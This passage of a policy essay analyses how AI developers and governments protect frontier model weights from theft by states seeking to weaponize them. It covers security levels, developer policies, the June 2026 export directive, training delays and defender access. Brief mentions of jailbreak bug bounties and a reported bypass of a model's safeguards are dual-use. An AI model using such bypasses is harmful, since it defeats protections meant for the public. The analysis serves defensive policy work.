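Few states have enough chips to use a stolen model in this way, but many could use one to run a hacking campaign. Both companies recommend the most security for the capability that the fewest thieves could exploit. That can still be right if the harm would be large enough, but it does more to protect a lead in AI than to protect the victims of a smaller state's hackers.

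Anthropic's own plans are again more modest than its recommendations. It intends to complete "moonshot" research projects on unprecedented levels of security against the best-resourced attackers, and to keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development. Anthropic says it had launched the projects by April 2026. They may eventually produce defences that work against states, but a promise to do research is weaker than a promise to reach SL4 by the time a model crosses the threshold.

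Even SL4 is not meant to stop a state's top-priority operations. Neither Anthropic nor Google recommends SL5 for any capability, although the *SL5 Standard* (2026) now offers requirements for that level.

Anthropic adds the unusual condition that developers in a credible industry-wide safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. If American and Chinese developers both joined such a regime, Anthropic could in principle focus its security on other attackers. That would make sense if the regime also bound the two governments' intelligence services, which seems much harder than binding the companies.

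### Old baselines and ways out

A threshold also depends on what the developer compares the model with. Google measures the harm against a world without generative AI. Anthropic compares against the best models of 2023 for novel weapons, and OpenAI compares against the tools of 2021 for known biological and chemical threats. For a theft, the comparison that matters is with the best model the state would otherwise have, and none of the three developers makes that comparison.

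Suppose a design task takes a state laboratory 100 days without AI, 55 days with the best open-weight model and 50 days with Model X. Model X saves 50 days compared with no AI, so it might well cross a threshold. But stealing it would save the laboratory only five days, because it can already use the open-weight model. A baseline that excludes current open-weight models is useful for identifying dangerous models, but it can greatly overstate the harm from a theft.

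Google partly corrects for this. It may lower the security level it recommends if other public models are about as capable and less protected. It can also accept a lower level if it judges its existing security adequate, for example because other developers protect similar models to the same degree. The first exception is sound for weaponization, because a state that can download an equally good model gains little from stealing one. The second is risky because, if every leading developer is at SL3 or below, a developer that matches the others still can't keep out a capable state.

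Google believes its recommended security levels will be effective only if the whole field applies them. This is true when several developers have equally dangerous models, since a thief can steal from the least secure one. But when one developer is months ahead in some skill, as Anthropic was in hacking in the spring of 2026, its security matters a lot even if nobody else improves theirs.

The European Union has a similar exception in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's security commitment does not apply to a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one open-weight model. This comes close to using the best alternative model as the baseline. But the exception would work badly if a developer compared only general ability, because a model that is mediocre overall may be better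 than any open-weight model at one dangerous task.

For other models with systemic risk, the Code requires each developer to define a "Security Goal" specifying which attackers its security should stop. The goal has to cover insiders, non-state outsiders, and any other attackers the developer expects given what its models can do, so it must include states only if the developer expects them to attack. The requirement applies to the model as a whole, with no separate security level for hacking or weapons capabilities.

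### States as customers

Companies write more openly about weaponization when they discuss access. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that authoritarian governments could use illicitly distilled models for offensive cyber operations, disinformation campaigns and mass surveillance. This very nearly describes the weaponization goal, but the warning is about models trained on Claude's answers. A government with stolen weights could do the same things with a better model.

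Anthropic also considers states when it tests its filters. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal of matching the combined ability of all its bug bounty participants to find jailbreaks. The company hoped this would help it stay ahead of even state-sponsored teams trying to get past its safeguards. It met the goal for its biological weapons filters on 6 October 2026. Better filters make rented access to a model less useful to a foreign weapons laboratory, but a laboratory that stole the model would not face them.

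Stricter access controls can make stealing a model's weights more attractive. rud.is reports that Anthropic expects this, because identity checks and defences against distillation make it harder to use a model without safeguards by any other route. A developer that tightens access without also improving the security of its weights may shift some of the danger from misuse of access to theft.

### The June 2026 export directive

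The American government's main attempt so far to keep frontier models away from foreign spies also restricted access. In early June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and limited Mythos 5 to a small group of approved users. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company's chief executive a letter placing both models under export controls. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported that the controls covered every location outside the United States and all foreign persons.

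Anthropic would need a licence to give any foreign national access to the models, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Bloomberg in News Times, 2026). The company had 90 minutes to comply, a person close to it told The Irish Times (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026). The order applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not easily separate American from foreign users on that scale, so it switched off both models for everyone.

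The government did not publish the letter, but journalists saw copies. Freifeld (2026) reports in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models or obtain them through someone else. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to put temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when goods or technology might reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

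The reason for the fear is less clear. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick had not explained why the restrictions were necessary, beyond citing the laws. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Anthropic instead thought the government was worried about a reported bypass of its safeguards, and the company called that bypass minor and common to other models.

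Both explanations could be true, since a foreign group might have used such a method. Just Security also mentions speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic because of an earlier dispute between them over military use of its models. None of the three explanations involves stolen weights.

Officials had reasons to see the models as potential weapons. The day before the letter, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that the tool had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours, citing the general who leads the NSA. An unnamed official later gave the Associated Press a milder account, reported in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The NSA declined to comment. Warner's description may exaggerate what a foreign agency could have done, because finding flaws in a system during a test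 arranged by its owner is easier than breaking into it from abroad.

More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the government to lift the order. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that taking them away could hurt American defenders more than adversaries. Their argument is strong if a foreign agency could rent a closed model of similar ability from another company, but weaker if the agency had to rely on free models, which were then still well behind at exploiting flaws.

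The government eased the order in stages. Freifeld reports talks between Anthropic and officials on 15 June. Three days later, members of Congress called the order a significant new use of export-control powers in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026). On 26 June the Commerce Department let some "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). Reddie's *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* (2026) quotes Lutnick's finding that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for them. The permission covered listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

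The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Users began regaining access the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). The restrictions had lasted 18 days. S&P Global reports that the head of the department's export-control bureau later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

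Just Security explains that the department regularly sends American companies private letters of this kind, mostly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. It had never used one so broadly. The concern was use by the military intelligence services of a few countries, but the order shut out nearly everyone in the world, including allies and the people defending hospitals and banks.

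The directive is still the clearest case of a government acting on the fear that a rival's spies would use a particular model, but it did almost nothing to prevent theft. A licence rule binds only the company and its customers, so it doesn't stop an intelligence service from copying the weights. The rule did keep Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models for a while, but that did little to protect the weights, because employees who can use a model usually can't copy them. If Beijing restricted foreign access to China's best models, as it has reportedly considered, that would do just as little to stop American spies from stealing them.

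The shutdown may have made a stolen copy more valuable to a foreign agency that had been renting the models, because nobody could have switched that copy off.

### Policies compared

In the table, "plan" means what Anthropic intends to do by itself and "industry" means what it recommends for all developers.

| Policy | Capability | Feared actor | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Helping people with basic training to make CBRN weapons | Individuals and small groups | ASL-3, which excludes targeted state attacks |
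| Anthropic, 2025 (CBRN-4) | Substantially helping a state's CBRN programme | Moderately resourced states | ASL-4, not yet defined |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Known chemical and biological weapons | Individuals and small teams | Plan: ASL-3. Industry: precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Well-resourced teams | Plan: at least ASL-3. Industry: roughly SL4 |
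| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Automated research, tested only for AI | Anyone, including teams backed by top states | Plan: security research and monitoring. Industry: roughly SL4 |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Hacking and influence campaigns | No threshold | No level set |
| Google, version 3.1 | CBRN weapons | Actors with low to medium resources | SL2+ |
| Google, version 3.1 | Hacking | Not specified, but notes that states may be interested | SL2+ |
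| Google, version 3.1 | Manipulation | Not specified | SL2+ |
| Google, version 3.1 | Substantially faster AI research | Any thief who could build stronger models | SL3 |
| Google, version 3.1 | Fully automated AI research | Any thief with enough computing power | SL4 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biology and chemistry, hacking, AI self-improvement | Novices for known biological and chemical threats; otherwise no particular employer or state | Own controls at High; halt at Critical until it has defined adequate ones |
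| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Any model with systemic risk, unless an open-weight model is better | Insiders, non-state outsiders and others the developer expects | The developer's own Security Goal |
| US export directive, June 2026 | Everything Fable 5 and Mythos 5 can do | Foreign military intelligence | A licence for foreign access, with no level set for the weights |

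## How the weaponization goal changes what needs protection

Defending a model against states costs far more than defending it against criminals, so developers need to know which abilities justify the expense. Google and Anthropic both recommend their strongest security for models that can automate AI research. A developer that also wants to keep states from weaponizing a stolen model has to defend models with a few other abilities against states, and has to start sooner.

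### Six abilities compared

For a model with only one dangerous ability, the table shows whom each goal is meant to keep out and roughly which security level would be enough. The levels are judgements based on who could use the ability and how long the harm would last.

| Ability | Non-state misuse goal | Lead-denial goal | Weaponization goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping novices with known biological or chemical agents | Terrorists and lone individuals: SL3 | No extra security | Weapons programmes gain little: no extra security |
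| Designing new agents at expert level | Well-funded terrorist groups: SL3 | No extra security | States with laboratories: SL4 |
| Autonomous hacking | Ransomware gangs: SL3 | No extra security | Many states: SL4, until a free model is as good |
| Codebreaking | Few criminals could use it: SL3 | No extra security | Large signals intelligence agencies: SL5 |
| Mass persuasion | Commercial propagandists: SL2 | No extra security | States gain little: no extra security |
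| Automated AI research | Few criminals have the chips: SL3 | Major rivals: SL5 | The same rivals: SL5 |

The weaponization goal doesn't change how much protection is needed for a model's ability to help novices or persuade mass audiences. State laboratories don't employ novices, and most state propaganda lacks an audience rather than good writers. The goal also doesn't change how much protection is needed for models that can automate AI research, because the few states with enough chips to exploit them are already targets of lead denial.

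The goal of preventing weaponization raises the security level needed for the design of new agents from SL3 to SL4. Small or stalled weapons programmes have the most to gain from a stolen model, and SL4 should stop most of their governments' attempts at theft. The case for SL5 would be stronger if a model could offer ideas that even a major programme lacks, but no expert in Anthropic's trials has yet rated a model that highly.

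Protection against hacking also goes up to SL4, but not to SL5, which would cost much more and prevent little additional harm. Most governments that can mount a top-priority operation (OC5) already have good models, so they gain less from a theft than weaker thieves do. Russia is an exception, since it has very capable hackers but too few chips to compete at the frontier. A developer worried mainly about Russian hackers would have a better case for SL5.

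If thieves want to use a model as a weapon, the need to protect its codebreaking ability increases the most. The agencies with the largest archives of recorded messages are also among the most capable thieves, and the victims can't undo the harm once those messages are read. A new method of attack on an encryption system might fit in a few pages, so the developer would have to guard the model's findings as carefully as its weights. These concerns apply only to a model that can find weaknesses specialists have missed.

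The weaponization goal can justify less security than a general rule that every leading or dangerous model needs protection from states, although adding it to other goals can't lower the security a model needs. A model that is the best in the world at office work but mediocre at hacking could stay at SL3, unless its developer also wanted to deny rivals the lead. An old model could return to SL3 once a freely downloadable model matched it at everything a state might want. Developers need to test their models before relaxing security, and RAND suggests that strong measures could apply by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed yet.

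### If hacking comes before automated research

In June 2026 Amodei wrote that models like Mythos Preview already posed real risks to cybersecurity. He thought biological risks might soon follow, and that serious risks from AI acting on its own might come shortly after that. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Suppose a developer follows Google's thresholds and waits for fully automated AI research before moving to SL4. If automated research arrives in March 2028, and models became dangerous enough at hacking with Mythos Preview in April 2026, a developer trying to prevent weaponization would need SL4 protection 23 months earlier. The difference could be smaller, because improvements in programming help models with both hacking and AI research. Lead denial also gives some reason to keep states out before 2028, since a stolen model saves a rival months of work even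 if it can't do research by itself.

The earlier date need not apply to every model, because free models soon catch up at hacking. If a developer finishes a stronger model every three months and each stays ahead of free models for seven months, the top of AISI's estimated range, only two or three of its finished models need SL4 for their hacking skills at any time. The developer could move its older models to less secure servers.

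Keeping states out also protects against sabotage. Thiergart (2025) argues in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, that sabotage will become more tempting as AI takes over AI research, even between evenly matched rivals. A developer whose systems were sabotaged at that point might never make up the lost weeks or months. Developers would therefore still need strong security around the systems that train their newest models, even if a thief would gain little from the weights.

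### Is the weaponization goal redundant?

A developer might object that a state attacking a power grid with a stolen model is simply misusing it, as a better-funded criminal would. In principle this is right, because a thorough misuse policy would list every likely user, estimate what the model adds for each, and arrive at the same requirements as the table.

Developers have mostly written their misuse policies with amateurs and small groups in mind. States also want different things from a model, so adapting these policies by treating states as stronger criminals would give too much weight to a model's ability to help novices and too little to its ability to break codes.

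Another objection is that any lead in AI eventually becomes a military lead, so denying rivals the lead already covers weaponization. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, is most concerned about authoritarian governments building stronger models than America's, which they could use to gain permanent military superiority or to repress their own people. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, warns that China could gain "a strategic monopoly on global power" if it developed human-level AI first. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that stolen models could both strengthen China's armed forces and hackers and help its developers catch up.

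This is a strong argument about a several-year contest between the two leading AI powers. It doesn't cover a small country that would use a stolen model to attack a neighbour but has no hope of leading in AI.

The two goals also call for different measures. In his November essay, Amodei calls for the United States to maintain export controls while it seeks coordination with China on AI safety. Those controls can slow a rival's research but would hardly affect a hacking campaign. If a rival catches up, there is no lead left to protect, but Thiergart points out that other countries with skilled hackers might still want to attack the leading developers' systems.

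The most practical objection is that the whole model needs the security level its strictest goal calls for. A company can't protect a model's hacking skills at SL4 and its writing skills at SL2, because both are in the same weights. Once a model can automate AI research, lead denial calls for SL5, the highest level, so the weaponization goal can't raise the requirement.

The objection is correct about that model. Until that model exists, though, the weaponization goal may well be the strictest of the three, and a developer that ignored it might stop at SL3. The goal will still matter after that for smaller models that are good at hacking or chemistry but can't do AI research.

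A developer could also make two versions of a model, selling one trained without the most dangerous material and keeping the full version on a few well-guarded servers. Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that such material is hard to remove well.

### What stronger security would cost

Developers don't publish their security levels. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry effort on SL5, gave a personal estimate in May 2025 that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 and some much further behind. The disputed assessments from December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3, which suggests that progress has been slow since Thiergart's estimate.

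The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that Thiergart helps lead, aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. About 100 people work on the technical side, including security engineers from AI developers, government specialists and data centre operators. The first version of their SL5 Standard focuses on things that take years to arrange, such as constructing buildings and buying hardware. In the best case, a developer could have SL5 ready just before OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher, but it could also be ready more than a year after that date.

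Strict security would slow research. Secret government programmes usually give each person only the information their own task requires, but Thiergart thinks this would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. American security clearances take too long, and foreign citizens make up a large share of the companies' technical staff. Putting engineers and data centres together at a remote desert site would be secure, but few engineers want to move there. Nobody yet knows whether a model could keep answering customers' requests at SL5.

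The SL5 Standard is meant to limit these drawbacks by keeping the systems that handle weights in separate enclaves while other research continues on a wider network. It leaves open whether long-distance links between sites can withstand state attackers. If they can't, staff would have to carry large amounts of data between sites on physical storage, which could make training one model across several sites impractical.

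Strict security can undermine the lead-denial goal by slowing research. If it slows a developer's research by a fifth, the developer loses about ten weeks of progress a year, and a six-month lead disappears in two and a half years without any theft. This is less of a problem for the weaponization goal, because slower research at the developer doesn't help a foreign hacking unit unless defenders were relying on the next model.

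SL4 looks more realistic than SL5 for now. Thiergart describes SL5 as the level that companies can't reach without government cooperation, which implies that a determined developer could reach SL4 alone. SL5 would be least burdensome for models that a company keeps for its own research, since they don't have to serve customers. Fortunately, the abilities that most need SL5, codebreaking and automated AI research, are also useful without customers.

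Governments could help pay for security. Thiergart suggests offering cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules to companies that reach a certain security level, and having intelligence agencies test companies' security. An essay from IFP, an American think tank, proposes a national sprint towards SL5. Its writers helped create RAND's security levels.

Arnold wants the law to set requirements according to risk. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. Medium-risk models would need safety tests, and their weights would have to be kept secret. Only the most dangerous models would need government-audited data centres and vetted staff.

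Most of Arnold's criteria for sorting models are general abilities, such as autonomous decision-making and strategic planning. Another is dual-use potential (usefulness for both civilian and military purposes), which would matter more when the goal is to prevent weaponization. A narrow program that only finds software flaws might have no strategic ability and still be a very good weapon.

### Delaying a model until security improves

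A developer whose security has reached only SL3 can wait if its next model needs SL4. Anthropic did this in November 2026, when it put off pretraining (the first main stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, until January.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that Anthropic paused mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what people intend. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the decision.

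Anthropic doesn't say in its explanation whom the new security is meant to keep out. It mentions China only to point out that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company's stock market prospectus also attributes the delay to protecting its weights from theft, but the article doesn't link the delay to any particular thief. Anthropic therefore cites theft but not specifically theft by states, though it may well have had states in mind, given the gap it had admitted in its August risk report.

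Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't easily check this, but a misleading statement in a prospectus can have serious legal consequences, which is some reason to believe the company.

In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had also paused general releases of some finished models until its misuse filters improved, and had limited its own staff's use of one model. Pausing a release does little to prevent theft because the weights already exist, though limiting internal use may reduce the number of people and machines that can reach them. Delaying training protects the next model better because there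 are no weights to steal yet.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. The delay therefore does little to slow AI down. Its value against theft depends on how much harder the weights will be to steal in January. Six weeks is long enough to tighten access rules and remove unnecessary copies of the weights, but not to build a new data centre.

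A delay is most useful when a particular protection is only weeks away. Waiting for SL5 would take one to three years, longer than the lead the developer is trying to protect. By then, anyone could probably download a model with the same hacking skills, so the wait would have prevented very little harm.

If rules applied to all companies, each would lose less by waiting. Ortutay reports that Amodei favours blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. An American law like this would not bind Chinese developers. Lifland argues that the American lead over China is too short for a domestic slowdown to make AI safe, but that argument is mainly about keeping AI under human control, which might take much longer than stopping one dangerous theft.

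### Keeping the weights in fewer places

A developer can also keep very few copies of the model while still using it. RAND points out that the size of frontier models makes unauthorised copying easier to detect or prevent. Text answers are far smaller, so a site that sends out only text needs only a low-bandwidth connection to the outside.

Suppose Model X takes up 2.8 terabytes and each running copy writes 5,000 tokens per second, at four bytes per token. One copy then produces 20 kilobytes of text per second. If the site's connection could carry no more than that, sending out the weights would take about four and a half years. If the connection were scaled up to serve 100 copies, it would take 16 days, and for 1,000 copies, less than two. A developer running fewer copies could therefore have much more time to notice a theft. Limiting the connection does not stop someone who can physically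 reach the machines, so the site also needs guards and careful control of storage devices.

The drawback is that the company can serve fewer customers. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to about 20 organisations approved by the American government, according to a blog post by the company SmarterX. OpenAI complied with the restriction but objected to making it normal, arguing that it keeps the best tools from people who need them. A short customer list helps protect the weights only if the developer uses the lower demand to run the model at fewer, better-guarded sites.

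### Giving defenders a head start

Another way to reduce the harm of a theft is to help the likely victims beforehand. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives outside organisations access to Mythos models for defensive work. In June 2026 Anthropic extended it to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. According to the blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), these included organisations in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. At least one company, Moonshot, was faster, releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October.

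Giving defenders early access to a model helps even if no one steals it. Suppose a state's hackers would do 36 points of harm in the next six months with a stolen model or 18 with a free one, and the chance of theft is 10 per cent. The expected harm is 0.1 × 36 + 0.9 × 18 = 19.8 points. Lowering the chance of theft to 8 per cent through better security reduces this to 19.4. If early access instead lets defenders fix enough flaws to lower the harm to 32 points with a stolen model and 17 with a free one, the expected harm falls to 18.5. These numbers are invented, but real repairs would have the same kind of advantage because they also stop attackers who use free models.

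The benefit depends on how fast organisations can make repairs, and many are slow. Early access also works less well for other abilities. It can't protect messages that a rival has already recorded, and defences against a new biological agent might not be ready until years after the thief obtained the design.

### Accepting the risk

Accepting the risk of theft by states makes sense when the stolen model would add little to what states can already do. That is probably true of most models that help only novices or propagandists, and of hacking models that a free model will soon match. Accepting the risk is much harder to justify for a model that can break widely used encryption or design new biological weapons. A developer that can't protect such a model should avoid training it if tests of smaller versions show that it would have one of these abilities. If the ability appears unexpectedly,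 the developer should move the weights to an isolated site and stop offering the model to customers until the developer's security improves.

Developers that accept the risk should at least tell their government what the model can do, even if they never plan to sell it. The Cipher Brief warns that Chinese hackers could otherwise know more about advanced American models than American security officials do. A government that already knew the danger could warn likely targets as soon as it suspected a theft, without waiting for the developer to prove it.
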